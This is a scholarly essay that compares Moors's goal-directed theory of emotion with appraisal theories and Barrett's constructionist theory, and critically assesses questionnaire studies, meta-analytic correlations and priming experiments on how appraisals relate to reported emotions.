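Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby (2017), in *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints*, argue that emotions are evolved programs that coordinate the mind's many specialized programs. Coordination is needed because a program that helps with one problem may do harm when the mind faces another. On this view, fear might sharpen the woman's hearing, ready her legs and suppress her hunger all at once. Moors reports that they link danger to a set of behaviors, such as fleeing and, if that is impossible, fighting, so they do not expect danger always to cause flight.

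Moors thinks a link this abstract explains very little. Saying that danger makes people seek safety only means that they try to reduce a discrepancy with their goal of being safe, which doesn't explain why one person runs and another fights. This is a strong reply about the choice of action, but it is less convincing about coordination. Moors says that bodily changes prepare particular actions, so running requires active legs whether the runner is frightened or jogging, but this explains the woman's sharper hearing less well than it explains her active legs.

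Vanessa Sennwald, Eva Pool and David Sander raised the case of addiction, in which people may pursue a drug that they no longer enjoy. If the drug has lost its value, a mechanism that multiplies value by expectancy should not lead people to pursue it. Moors suggests that the drug may still serve some other goal, or that taking it has become a goal in itself. Either could be true, but she needs evidence of the goal besides the behavior it is meant to explain. Otherwise, she could add a goal whenever behavior looks pointless, and no behavior could count against her theory.

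Several commentators, including Barrett, argued that emotions are real because people who think they are angry act differently. Moors agrees that the belief has effects. But someone who jumps out of a window because she believes she has supernatural powers still has no powers. The comparison works against anyone who infers from these effects that anger has its own mechanism. It works less well against a theorist who thinks that categorizing oneself as angry is part of what anger *is*, because on that view the belief is not separate from the emotion, whereas the jumper's belief is separate from the powers.

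### Integration or third theory

Moors denied in her reply that her theory was "a mere blend", saying that it abandons the stimulus-driven approach of dimensional appraisal theory. In the original paper, she had accepted several interpretations of the theory, writing that she "could live with" all of them. She called it an elaboration of appraisal theory insofar as goal relevance, goal congruence and perhaps expectedness keep a role, and of Russell's theory insofar as it supplies mechanisms he had left to others. She also allowed that it might no longer be a theory of emotion.

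Moors's later classification, in *Demystifying Emotions* (2022), is clearer. It lists goal-directed theories as a family alongside appraisal and psychological constructionist theories. She presents her own theory in the chapter *Response Evaluation Theories*, a name that refers to the evaluation of possible responses. She describes her theory as proactive and traditional theories as reactive, both on PhilPeople, a website where philosophers list their work, and in *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026), a new defense of the theory.

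Appraisal theorists see more continuity. Stussi, Sander and colleagues (2026) stress how much Moors's theory overlaps with their own, and use both to explain why people seek or avoid information. In *The CODA Model*, Lennie and Eerola (2022) merge the two original theories into an account of emotions evoked by music, with goal-directed appraisal at the center. They discuss Moors's model separately, as another skeptical theory.

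Moors's critics now mostly attack her denial that emotion is a scientific concept. A common counterexample is recalcitrance, in which an emotion persists against the person's judgment. Someone at the edge of a glass floor may know that it is safe and still be too frightened to step onto it. Avoiding the floor should have little utility for someone who doesn't expect to fall. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* (2025) accepts that emotional episodes involve decisions but argues that recalcitrance requires two emotional mechanisms. *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026) likewise denies that emotions are goal-directed cycles, and Kılıç argues that irrational behavior can't be explained without the concept of emotion.

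Moors could answer that the person at the edge may consciously believe that the glass will hold while unconsciously expecting to fall, since beliefs in her theory are unconscious by default. That would again need independent evidence. She could also call this one of the special cases in which the stimulus-driven mechanism prevails, but a visitor can stand at the edge for ten minutes, so a lack of time would not explain why it prevails. In the subtitle of her *Author Reply* (2026), she claims only that goal-directed cycles explain *most* phenomena called emotions. Pacherie questions the conclusion in a different way, by distinguishing two types of goal-directed process. If one of them were typical of emotional episodes, Moors could be right that emotional behavior is goal-directed but wrong that nothing sets it apart.

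Moors tried to integrate the two theories and ended up with a third theory of behavior. It claims that people usually act on the expected utility of their options from the first moment of an emotional episode, which neither of the original theories claimed. It also changes what appraisal does, because control and agency now affect the woman's urge to run only by changing what she expects from running. The agreement Moors started from is therefore better evidence that the two families of theories have converged than the theory she ended with. But Moors partly created that agreement herself. In 2014, she was already describing an appraisal theory that explains the tendency to attack or avoid without addressing whether it is emotional, which is close to Russell's view and further from Scherer's.

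## Barrett's reasons for keeping the theories apart

Moors grouped dimensional appraisal theory with Russell's theory because proponents of both are skeptical about the everyday concept of emotion. In a commentary on that proposal, Barrett calls Moors a kindred spirit and agrees that the usual division into basic emotion, appraisal and construction theories hides differences within each family. But she places Scherer's and Moors's appraisal theories with basic emotion theories, in a group she calls classical, and Russell's theory with her own. In her grouping, Clore and Ortony's appraisal theory, which only describes experience, is close to the constructionist theories.

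Barrett points out that every grouping of theories reflects a scientist's purposes, because people form categories by attending to some similarities and ignoring others. Her own grouping does too, and it is useful only if the theories really differ in the ways she describes.

### Two kinds of essentialism

Barrett distinguishes two essentialist beliefs. The first, which she traces to John Locke, is that all instances of a category share a deep, unchanging cause that makes them what they are. A basic emotion theorist who thinks the same brain circuit causes every instance of fear holds this belief. The second, which she traces to Plato, is that the instances share a typical pattern, or that the category has one best example. Someone who expects frightened people to have wide eyes, a fast pulse and an urge to flee holds this second belief. Theorists who hold both usually think that the deep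 cause produces the pattern.

Barrett calls the pattern a fingerprint. The prints a finger leaves vary with the oils on the skin and the surface it touches, but the ridges on the finger stay the same. Basic emotion theorists likewise expect the signs of fear to vary somewhat, and they attribute the variation to chance or to people controlling what they show. So a theorist can allow for variation and still be an essentialist.

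Barrett's description fits discrete appraisal theory well. For Lazarus, an appraisal of danger underlies every instance of fear, and fear comes with a typical set of responses. Dimensional appraisal theory is a poor fit because it allows an unlimited number of appraisal profiles, none of which is the profile for fear. Barrett nevertheless cites Scherer as holding that each emotion category has its own configuration of appraisals.

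Moors had already answered the charge in her 2014 *Author Reply* to an earlier group of critics. She says that the dimensional version is not essentialist about specific emotions, and that it therefore tries to explain the tendency to flee rather than fear. It may or may not be essentialist about the components. Brosch also thinks critics exaggerate when they say appraisal theorists treat emotions as natural kinds, meaning categories that exist in nature however people sort things. He says most appraisal theorists would accept that there are as many emotional states as appraisal outcomes.

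Barrett concedes much of this in a footnote. She writes that dimensional theorists no longer expect each basic emotion to have a fingerprint, but now expect each appraisal value or profile to cause its own synchronized set of bodily changes. The remaining charge is that they believe in fingerprints for appraisals, so that low control, for example, would have a signature in the body, as fear was once thought to have.

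That is a fair description of Scherer's theory, but it is hard to see why it is an objection. Doctors make no mistake about categories when they expect low blood sugar to make people tremble. Whether low control has typical effects is an empirical question. The computer program's failure to detect control from recordings of people's brains or faces is a bigger problem for Scherer than the charge of essentialism.

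Barrett also says that classical theories are nearly impossible to refute, because someone who believes in a hidden essence can keep believing in it when nobody finds it. Ortony, of the OCC model, and Douglas Medin described this habit of mind in 1989. Her criticism applies better to a fear circuit that nobody has found than to a link between one appraisal and one muscle, because an experimenter can test that link.

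### Processes that serve the whole mind

According to Barrett, constructionists explain happiness, fear, beliefs and perceptions by the same "domain-general" processes, which are not reserved for one kind of mental state. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida (2024) present this as a way to study emotion together with memory, perception and behavior. Barrett says dimensional appraisal theorists reject domain-general mechanisms. Her evidence is that Moors attributes emotional and unemotional episodes to different appraisals.

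This doesn't follow, because the appraisals differ only in degree. Moors points out in her reply to Barrett that if the mind has a detector of goal relevance, the detector should produce every degree of relevance. Similarly, a thermometer doesn't need a second mechanism to register a fever.

Brosch makes a related distinction between the mechanism of an appraisal and its outcome. The mechanism that detects an obstacle to a person's goals may use a brain region that also monitors how well she is performing a task. The process becomes emotional when it produces a result relevant to her concerns and begins to change her body.

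Barrett's own theory also combines a general process with a particular kind of content. In her account, the brain categorizes sensations all the time, and it constructs an emotion when the concepts it uses are emotion concepts. The two theories differ on which content makes an episode emotional, but both are compatible with domain-general mechanisms.

Barrett also borrows the biological concept of degeneracy, which means that different structures can produce the same outcome. For example, different antibodies can bind to the same target, and different sets of genes can produce the same trait. She argues that different brain states can likewise produce instances of the same emotion, so nobody should expect one mechanism to produce them all.

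This is a good argument against a single circuit for fear, but Moors's version of appraisal theory already includes degeneracy. A person can either work out that a situation is hard to control or remember this from a similar case, and both processes produce the same appraisal value. Degeneracy does create a practical problem for research on appraisal. If many processes can make the woman's heart race, researchers cannot infer from her racing heart that she has appraised anything.

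### Variation within a category

Darwin treated a species as a population of varied individuals instead of a set of imperfect copies of one type. Barrett thinks of emotion categories in the same way. She gives three examples of happiness, and a dimensional appraisal theorist might analyze them roughly like this:

| Barrett's example | How it feels | A possible appraisal profile |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a challenging task without errors and hearing applause | Pleasant and activated | Helps an important goal, high control |
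| Feeling rested after a good night's sleep | Pleasant and calm | Helps a less important goal, expected |
| Wanting to share a success with a friend who can't be reached | Unpleasant | The success helps one goal, the friend's absence hinders another, and control is low |

The variety is no problem for appraisal theorists, because different appraisal profiles should produce different episodes. Variation within a category counts against a theory only if the theory uses that category, and appraisal theorists have no reason to call the last episode happiness. They might describe it as a mixture of satisfaction and frustration. For Barrett, the episode is happiness if the brain makes sense of it using the concept of happiness.

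Barrett's chapter on misconceptions describes how researchers have trained computer programs to distinguish emotions by bodily measurements. The patterns found in one study have failed to hold in another, even with the same stimuli and methods. This too is a problem for the view that fear has its own bodily pattern, but not for the view that only particular appraisals have typical effects.

Brosch also thought that appraisal theorists regard the bodily changes in an emotion as useful preparation for dealing with the situation, while construction theorists put less emphasis on their usefulness. Barrett's chapter narrows that gap, because she says instances of fear are highly functional in their situations even though the category of fear has no single function.

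A harder problem for dimensional appraisal theory is that people can react differently to situations with the same appraisal profile. Moors agrees with Barrett that variation may be the rule, but says it still needs explaining. In an example she takes from Russell, someone threatened by a tiger runs away from it, while someone who hears her train entering the station and might miss it runs toward it. Moors thinks her goal-directed theory can explain the difference, because it is useful to run away from the tiger but toward the train.

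But Moors also says that theories with fixed links between features of a situation and action tendencies make plausible predictions only in typical contexts. She includes dimensional appraisal theory among them, which supports Barrett's criticism. In 2014, Moors had defended dimensional appraisal theory by saying that there is no limit to the number of factors that can influence the components. She also quoted Ellsworth's admission that appraisal theories can find the right branch of the emotional tree but not the right twig. By 2017, she described adding more and more factors as a way to protect such theories without giving positive evidence for them.

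Barrett's later view is more convincing, because a theorist who can add a factor whenever people behave differently will never have to give up the theory.

Barrett's theory has a similar weakness. She says that what people do when they are happy depends on what worked best for them in similar situations in the past. That could explain why one person laughs and another slams a fist on the table, but only if researchers can tell in advance which past situations the brain will treat as similar. They could test this by finding people who appraise an insult in the same way but have learned different things about anger, and using their histories to predict who will shout. If the histories didn't improve on predictions made from the appraisals alone, Barrett's theory would have described the variation without explaining it.

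### Common ground with descriptive appraisal theories

Barrett says that constructionist and descriptive appraisal theories share population thinking and domain-general mechanisms. She is willing to describe emotional events by appraisal dimensions, alongside pleasure and activation, as long as nobody treats these dimensions as mechanisms.

Barrett noted in her chapter that Ortony and Clore still give all instances of an emotion a shared psychological meaning, whereas in her own theory the meaning also varies between instances. If this shared meaning is acceptable because Ortony and Clore only describe experience, then her main objection to Scherer is that he makes causal claims about appraisal.

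Moors adds that a purely descriptive appraisal theory does not specify a mechanism, so it is compatible in principle with discrete and dimensional appraisal theories and with her own goal-directed theory. Its compatibility with Barrett's theory is therefore weak evidence that appraisal and construction theories have converged.

### Whether appraisal can be predictive

Barrett illustrates the role of past experience with a picture of black and white blobs. Most people can't tell what it shows until they see the photograph of a cow that it was made from. When they look at the blobs again, their brains supply lines that aren't on the page, and they find it almost impossible not to see the cow.

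She thinks the brain makes sense of the body in the same way, but in advance. It generates many possible predictions at once, each with some probability of fitting the situation. It first predicts what the heart, hormones and muscles will need to do, and then what those changes will feel like. The predictions that best fit the incoming signals become the person's perception and guide their actions.

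The cow example shows that knowledge shapes perception, but not that knowledge acts before a stimulus arrives, because the blobs were on the page the whole time. Barrett relies on neuroscience for the second claim. She objects that Moors's mechanisms, which run from a stimulus to a response, don't fit what is known about the brain. Moors replies that her term "stimulus" also covers what the stimulus means to the person, such as a threat. This doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the brain does before the woman hears anything.

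Appraisal theorists have a better answer, which is that people can appraise what they expect as well as what they perceive. As the woman turns into the dark street, she may remember being robbed there and expect that it could happen again. She can evaluate another robbery as bad for her and hard to control, and her heart can speed up before she hears any footsteps. Expectedness has always been one of the appraisal criteria, and people can only judge an event to be unexpected if they already have expectations.

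Sennwald, Pool and Sander (2017) give some support to this answer in *Considering the Influence of the Pavlovian System on Behavior*. In Pavlovian learning, a signal such as a tone comes to produce a response because it has repeatedly preceded something like food. They argue that this response depends partly on the signal, but that the person's representation of the outcome can strongly influence it. They connect the outcome's value with the appraisal of whether something is relevant to one's concerns.

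Suppose a hungry man learns that a tone comes before chocolate, and then eats chocolate until he is sick of it. If the tone immediately stops making his mouth water, his mind has evaluated the *predicted* chocolate against his present needs. Barrett could say that signals from the man's full stomach led his brain to make a different prediction. The two explanations are similar, and both involve prediction.

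Accepting predictive appraisal would require a bigger change from Scherer than from Moors. In his model, the check for novelty comes before the checks for goal congruence and control. But if the woman evaluates a possible robbery before she hears anything, she judges it to be bad and hard to control before her brain registers that the footsteps are new. Scherer could say that this order applies only to unforeseen events, or that people go through the checks once for the event they expect and again for the event that happens. Moors's definition of appraisal already includes expectations as an input and does not specify the operations.

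### Whether an emotion needs an emotion concept

If dimensional appraisal theorists are not essentialists about fear, and if appraisal can be general and predictive, the main disagreement is about emotion concepts. Barrett thinks categorization with such a concept helps create the emotion, while Scherer and Moors treat it as an optional later step.

Constructionists still make Barrett's claim. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) attributes discrete experiences of emotion to affect combined with categorization. It describes categorization as using prior knowledge to predict that sensations belong to an instance of a specific emotion category. Kristen Lindquist, a frequent co-author of Barrett's, similarly defines emotions in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* (2026) as folk concepts that the brain uses to predict adaptive actions and, in turn, feelings.

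One could reconcile the theories by saying that appraisal theory explains the emotional episode and Barrett's theory explains how people come to experience it as fear. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar division, in which basic emotion theories explain emotion and Barrett's theory explains feeling. Barrett and 15 colleagues rejected that division in a 2025 paper, *The theory of constructed emotion*. They object to splitting emotion into an objective physical state and a subjective feeling, and they call basic emotion theories and Barrett's theory "intrinsically irreconcilable".

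They were writing about basic emotion theory, so this verdict may not apply to appraisal theory. But Barrett would have the same reason to reject a division of labor with Scherer. If an emotion concept helps the brain predict what the heart and muscles will need to do, it is involved from the start and doesn't just name the result. Dukes and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful and propose that analyzing emotions into interacting components could unify the field. However, their example of a constructionist who does this is Russell, whose view is easier to reconcile with appraisal theory than Barrett's.

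Barrett's claim could be bold or modest, depending on what counts as an emotion concept. In her 2017 commentary, she describes a concept as a group of predictions that the brain assembles from past experience and treats as similar for some purpose. A concept in this sense doesn't require a word, so a baby might have one. The woman's concept might draw on a past robbery and a narrow escape from a dog, which are similar for the purpose of staying safe. An appraisal theorist could say that she is using memory to evaluate the street as dangerous, and little disagreement would remain between the two theories.

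Barrett and Earl Miller titled a 2025 preprint *Categorization is "baked" into the brain*. But even if brains categorize everything, the woman's brain might categorize the street as dangerous without using the concept of fear. Barrett's claim requires an *emotion* concept, so she needs to say what distinguishes emotion concepts from other concepts.

The answer is clearer if the concepts are Lindquist's folk concepts, such as "anger" and "fear". She suggests that prediction itself might produce feelings of pleasure, displeasure and activation, so someone without the folk concept of fear could still feel bad and agitated. On this version of the theory, however, that person would not be having an instance of fear. If the person would also be less prepared to act than someone who has the concept, constructionists and appraisal theorists disagree about how emotions work. If the person's body and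 urges would be the same, the two sides disagree only about what to call the state.

Moors (2017) describes two experiments on emotion concepts. In a 2006 study by Lindquist, Barrett, Bliss-Moreau and Russell, people repeated an emotion word 30 times, which temporarily makes its meaning less accessible. They were then worse at recognizing that emotion in faces than when they had repeated the word three times. In a 2008 study, Lindquist and Barrett had people focus on either an angry or a frightened person in a picture. This affected how much risk they took in a later task, which suggests that they interpreted their own feelings differently.

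The 2006 study is about recognizing emotion in other people, so it provides little evidence about what the woman needs in order to be afraid. The 2008 study is better evidence for Barrett, because the concept seems to have changed what people did. But focusing on a frightened person may also make people feel less in control, which would be a change in appraisal. Neither study shows that an emotion *requires* a concept. Moors accepts that emotion concepts can influence behavior. For example, someone who thinks of her shouting as anger may expect others to tolerate it more, which makes her more likely to shout.

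A stronger test would be to study people who have lost the concept of fear. In a 2014 paper, Lindquist, Barrett and others found that losing semantic memory, the general knowledge of what things mean, impaired the perception of emotion but not of affect. Researchers could mildly frighten people who have this impairment, check that they still evaluate the situation as a threat, and measure their bodily responses and action tendencies. If these people prepared to escape just as others do, this would suggest the concept is needed only for recognizing and naming fear. If they felt bad and agitated but did not prepare for any particular action, Barrett would have much better evidence that emotion concepts help create the episode.

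## How well appraisals predict the emotion people report

Few people have lost their emotion concepts, so researchers mostly study the link between appraisals and emotions with questionnaires that ask people how they evaluated a situation and what they felt. They then check whether the evaluations predict the feeling. Appraisal theorists have collected such answers since the 1980s. The predictions are clearly better than chance, but construction theorists expect that too.

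### From ratings to an emotion word

Suppose the woman in the street fills in a questionnaire the day after her walk home. She rates how she appraised the footsteps on four criteria, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A theorist has written a typical profile of ratings for each of three emotion words, and a program picks the word whose profile is closest to her ratings. The numbers are invented.

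| | Her ratings | Fear | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Bad for her goals | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Caused by someone else | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Under her control | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Distance from her ratings** | | **3** | **4** | **8** |

The distance is the sum of the differences between her ratings and the profile, ignoring their signs. For fear it is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the smallest of the three distances, so the program predicts fear. If she also picked "fear" from a list of words, the prediction is a hit.

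Theorists can give some criteria more weight than others. If "caused by someone else" counted three times, the distances would be 5, 4 and 14, and the program would predict anger from the same answers. A theorist who chose the weights after seeing people's answers could therefore make the theory look better than it is.

A random guess among three emotion words is right a third of the time. But people don't use all emotion words equally often. If 60 out of 100 people say "fear", a program that always predicts fear is right 60 percent of the time without using anyone's ratings, so it is harder to beat than a random guess.

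### Accuracy for remembered episodes

Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth did one of the first studies of this kind, *Patterns of Cognitive Appraisal in Emotion* (1985). They asked 16 students to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate how they had appraised each experience. Earlier research had usually found only two dimensions of feeling, pleasantness and arousal. Smith and Ellsworth found six dimensions of appraisal, including certainty, expected effort and who was responsible, and the emotions differed on all of them. But they were comparing each emotion's average ratings, which can differ clearly even when single episodes are hard to classify.

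Scherer and Meuleman (2013), in *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds*, tried to classify single emotional episodes from people's appraisals of them. On a website in English, French or German, 5,969 people each described an emotional event, chose one or two words for it from a list of 13, and answered 25 questions about how they had appraised it. A program compared each person's answers with 13 profiles that came from Scherer's theory, not from the data. Its top prediction matched one of the person's words in 51 percent of cases. Since 72 percent of people chose two words, random guesses would have matched about 13 percent of the time.

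That is a good result for profiles that nobody had fitted to the answers. It looks weaker when the words are grouped into Scherer and Meuleman's four families: happiness, anger, shame or guilt, and distress, which includes fear and sadness. The program found the right family 59 percent of the time. Scherer and Meuleman compare this with the 25 percent expected from random guessing, but a program that always predicted distress would have been right 46 percent of the time, because that is the share of visitors who chose a distress word.

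The program beat that simple rule only because it recognized happiness. Among visitors who had chosen an unpleasant word, it picked the right family for 54 percent, while always predicting distress would have been right for 61 percent. It placed 740 visitors who had chosen an anger word in the distress family and only 474 in the anger family.

This comparison is a little harsh, because the program had no information about how common each family was. Its predictions were still somewhat informative about unpleasant episodes. When it predicted anger for one of them, the visitor had chosen an anger word 43 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for unpleasant episodes in general. But the study's evidence that appraisals distinguish pleasant from unpleasant emotions is much stronger than its evidence that they distinguish anger from fear, and Russell's core affect also distinguishes pleasant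 from unpleasant emotions.

People are also generous when they judge a diagnosis of their own feelings. In an earlier version of the program, Scherer showed people the diagnosis before asking whether it was correct, and they accepted one of its first two guesses in 78 percent of 231 cases. Visitors to the later version had to choose words for their feelings first, and one of the first two guesses matched in only 56 percent of cases. The two versions differed in other ways too, but in the later one, four out of five visitors whose words matched neither guess still said that the diagnosis was at least partly right.

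### Whether any appraisal is necessary for anger

A program can predict anger fairly well from blame even if some people get angry without blaming anyone. In 2003, Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues looked for such exceptions. They asked people to describe recent unpleasant situations in which one component of anger was present or absent, and to say what they had felt. The components were an obstacle to a goal, someone else being responsible, unfairness, control, and a tendency to act antagonistically.

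Blaming someone else was tied more to anger than to other unpleasant emotions. So was one kind of unfairness, in which another person acts as if he were entitled to more than he is. But none of the five components was necessary or sufficient for anger. For example, a man can be furious with a jammed printer although he knows it is nobody's fault, and a woman who blames her brother for a ruined holiday may just be sad.

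The second finding is consistent with Lazarus's and Roseman's theories, because in a discrete appraisal theory only the whole profile has to be sufficient. The first is harder to reconcile with them. If each of these components can be missing when people are angry, then no profile that includes any of them is necessary for anger. A discrete theorist could propose several profiles for anger, but would then have to give up the idea that anger has a single cause. The theorist could instead say that some people use the word "angry" loosely, but would then need a way to identify anger other than by what people call it.

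Dimensional theorists have never had to assume that all cases of anger share one appraisal profile. Kuppens and colleagues conclude that the link between appraisals and an emotion can hold in some circumstances and not in others, a conclusion that Barrett could also accept.

### The pooled results

*Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) combined the results of 309 studies covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. Three quarters of the links that theorists had predicted were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33. At that strength, one appraisal accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in how strongly people report an emotion, though several appraisals together can account for more. Yeo and Ong also found many links that nobody had predicted, and these were nearly as strong, with an average correlation of .27.

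These are some of the pooled correlations for three emotions. The ones in italics are not significantly different from zero.

| Appraisal | Anger | Fear | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else is responsible | .37 | *.07* | *−.01* |
| I am responsible | *.05* | .22 | .41 |
| I am under threat | .37 | .47 | .24 |
| I can control the situation | −.12 | −.30 | *−.05* |
| The situation fits my goals | −.31 | *−.11* | −.29 |

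Appraisals of responsibility separate anger from guilt very well. Appraisals of threat separate the emotions less well, because they go with all three and predict anger as strongly as blaming someone else does. This helps to explain why Scherer's program misclassified so many angry people as distressed, since an appraisal that rises in every unpleasant emotion can't show which one a person has.

Results also differ widely between studies. For anger and someone else's responsibility, the average correlation across 49 results has a 95 percent confidence interval of .30 to .43. But individual studies vary far more than chance would explain, so the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about zero to .7.

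Some of the spread must come from the questionnaires, since the researchers asked different questions about situations as varied as school exams, sports and cancer. Some of it may be real variation in what makes people angry. Yeo and Ong also left out 420 reports that did not give enough statistics, so the averages could change if those results became available.

### Do the ratings describe the episode or the word?

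A researcher might ask a man to recall a time when he felt guilty, and then ask how responsible he was for what happened. He can answer "very" without remembering anything about his state of mind, because feeling guilty means something like blaming oneself. His answer would then show only that he understands the word, not that he appraised himself as responsible at the time, let alone that this appraisal caused his guilt.

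Appraisals form a large part of what emotion words mean. Scherer and Meuleman describe a study in which speakers of 25 languages rated the meaning of 24 emotion words on 142 features, including bodily changes, expressions and action tendencies. A statistical model identified the right word in 82 percent of cases using all the features, and in 71 percent using only the 31 appraisal features. They take this as evidence that appraisals drive the other components of emotion. But the study measured what people mean by emotion words, and testing whether appraisals cause the other components requires studying emotions themselves.

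In the website data, visitors' average appraisals for each emotion word correlated .63 with the word's meaning and .54 with its profile in Scherer's theory. One would expect this if some visitors based their answers on the word's meaning.

Scherer and Meuleman reply that visitors had described the event in detail before they chose a word, so they had a real episode in mind. They also ask why most visitors would have added a second word if they were answering from the meaning of the first. Both replies have some force. But a visitor could remember the event well and still infer the appraisals from the emotion words she chose, and someone who calls her state "sadness and guilt" could draw on the meanings of both words.

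Scherer and Meuleman's last argument is statistical. If visitors had only reported word meanings, the theory should match those meanings at least as well as it matches the visitors' answers. On average it matches the meanings less well, with a correlation of .52 against .54 for the answers. This difference is tiny, and it favors their argument for only 7 of the 13 words. They admit that their design can't rule out that visitors only reported word meanings.

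People may also rely on what they know about situations. In *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, Enrica Troiano, Laura Oberländer and Roman Klinger (2023) collected 6,600 short descriptions of events. They asked each writer to describe an event that had caused a particular emotion and to rate the event on 21 appraisal criteria. Other people then read 1,200 of the descriptions and tried to work out the writers' emotions and appraisals.

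Readers could reliably infer people's appraisals from the texts, and so could computer programs trained on them. Including appraisals also improved the programs' predictions of the emotions. But the readers had not lived through the events. If a stranger can infer someone's appraisals from two sentences about a missed train, the person who missed it can do the same a year later, whether or not she made those appraisals at the time.

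### Designs that lower the risk

Researchers can weaken the influence of emotion words by leaving them out of the instructions. In *From Appraisal to Emotion*, Ellsworth and Smith (1988) asked people to recall unpleasant experiences that had involved a particular appraisal, such as someone else being responsible, and only then asked what they had felt. Kuppens and colleagues used a similar method. Ellsworth and Smith still found that different appraisals went with different emotions, although people usually reported a blend. So the link doesn't depend on giving people an emotion word first, but a person who remembers being wronged can still infer that she must have been angry.

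Another weakness of studies of memories is that people who recall different emotions also recall different events. In *Same Situation—Different Emotions* (2007), Matthias Siemer, Iris Mauss and James Gross put all their participants through the same laboratory situation. The participants felt different emotions, and their appraisals predicted how strongly they felt each one. People with similar emotions also reported similar appraisals.

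This is better evidence for appraisal theory, because differences between events can't explain it. Siemer and colleagues suggest that appraisals may be both necessary and sufficient for different reactions to a situation. That goes beyond their data, because they measured appraisals instead of changing them. A participant may have become irritated for some other reason, such as poor sleep, and blamed the experimenter afterwards.

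Memory matters less if people report their state while they are in it. In *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life* (Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues, 2008), 33 people recorded their appraisals and six emotions nine times a day for two weeks. Each emotion was more closely related to the appraisal that Smith and Lazarus had assigned to it than to the others, but the links were not one to one. The appraisals were core relational themes, such as blaming someone else, the theme for anger. These themes are so close in meaning to the emotion words that reports made in the moment do little to answer the objection about meaning.

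The strongest test of whether an appraisal affects an emotion is to change the appraisal and see whether the emotion changes. Yeo and Ong compared experiments with correlational studies, and the results differ greatly for some links, especially the one between control and anger. Moors describes the hypothesis that an obstacle makes people angry rather than afraid when it is easy to control. In 26 correlational results, however, people who felt more in control were slightly less angry (−.19). In four experiments the relation was positive, at about .3.

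Yeo and Ong classify the negative overall correlation as one theorists had predicted. But the profile for rage that Scherer and Meuleman use has high control and high power, so only the experimental results match Scherer's prediction. One possible explanation is that people who remember a situation as under their control also remember fixing it, which left them little to be angry about.

The correlation between anger and goal relevance fell from .32 to about zero in five experiments, while the correlation between guilt and personal responsibility rose from .37 to about .7 in three. The link between fear and threat hardly changed.

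Correlations between appraisals and emotions do not all shrink in experiments, as one might expect if they came only from the meaning of words. But this is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because in many experiments participants read a story, imagine that it is happening to them and say how they would feel. Someone who reads that she has carelessly broken a friend's vase knows which emotion word the researcher has in mind, so such an experiment may even increase the influence of word meaning on the correlations.

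The experiments are also few and mixed. In some, researchers induced an emotion and then measured appraisals, which tests whether emotions affect appraisals rather than the reverse. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers changed a real situation and measured something other than emotion words, such as choices or activity in the facial muscles or brain.

### What the theories expect

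Angkasirisan (2024), in *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*, complains that researchers mostly test each theory of emotion with methods designed for that theory. Appraisal theorists match evaluations to emotional experiences, while construction theorists rely heavily on how people use emotion words. Such studies can support or undermine one theory without comparing it with another. Studies that predict reported emotions from appraisals are a good example, because nearly every theory implies that they will succeed to some degree.

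Russell's script for fear includes how people typically evaluate its cause, so Scherer's program can serve equally well as a rough model of Russell's categorization or of Scherer's theory. Clore and Ortony expect appraisals to match emotion words because, in their model, appraisals distinguish one emotion from another.

Barrett also expects appraisals to match the emotion people report. If a person's concept of anger comes from past instances in which someone wronged her, she will usually report being wronged when she calls herself angry. But Barrett denies that instances of anger share a common core, so she would expect the appraisal profile for "anger" to change with the person and the situation. The large variation in the pooled results fits this expectation, although differences between questionnaires could also explain it.

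A researcher could test whether anger has the same appraisal profile across settings by giving the same people the same questionnaire at work and at home. The results would support discrete appraisal theory if the profile for anger at work also predicted which episodes people called anger at home, and Barrett's theory if each setting needed its own profile. Either result would be compatible with a dimensional theory.

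She doesn't expect perfect accuracy either, because words only approximate emotional states. The visitors to Scherer's website used 77 of the 78 possible pairs of words at least once, all except fear and contempt. This fits his theory, but also Russell's and Barrett's. Low accuracy would therefore count mainly against discrete theories, and high accuracy would not favor dimensional appraisal theory over construction theory.

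### Changing the concept and keeping the appraisals

An experimenter can separate the theories only by changing people's concepts without changing their appraisals. Lindquist and Barrett came closest to doing this in a 2008 experiment. They primed some people with the concept of fear, some with anger and some with neither. They then put part of each group into an unpleasant, activated state and left the rest in a neutral one. Only people who had both the fear prime and the unpleasant state became more cautious about risks.

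The neutral group makes this a better experiment than a simple comparison of fear and anger. The fear prime did not make people cautious in the neutral state, so thinking about a frightened person was not enough. The unpleasant state alone was not enough either, so the concept and the affect seem to have worked together, as Barrett theorizes.

But the fear prime may have worked by changing people's appraisals. Lindquist and Barrett interpret the caution as a sign that people experienced the world as threatening, which is an appraisal. Because the experiment didn't hold appraisals constant, it can't show that the concept had an effect of its own. It is also only one experiment with one measure of behavior, so it needs independent replication before anyone bases a theory on it.

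Most other research on priming emotion concepts is about recognizing emotions in others. *Effects of emotion words activation and satiation on facial expression perception* reports that people recognize emotional pictures faster after reading a word that names an emotion, such as "sadness", than after a word that merely has emotional associations, such as "death". However, in a study described in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, getting labels as feedback did not help American adults learn three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Barrett could answer this second finding by saying that a concept doesn't need a word. Neither finding concerns what people feel themselves.

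A more direct experiment could use the unpleasant noise again. The experimenter would tell all participants that someone in the next room is making the noise, and give them all the same chance of stopping it. She would prime half of them with anger and half with fear, then ask them all to rate their appraisals and name their feeling, and let them confront the person or leave.

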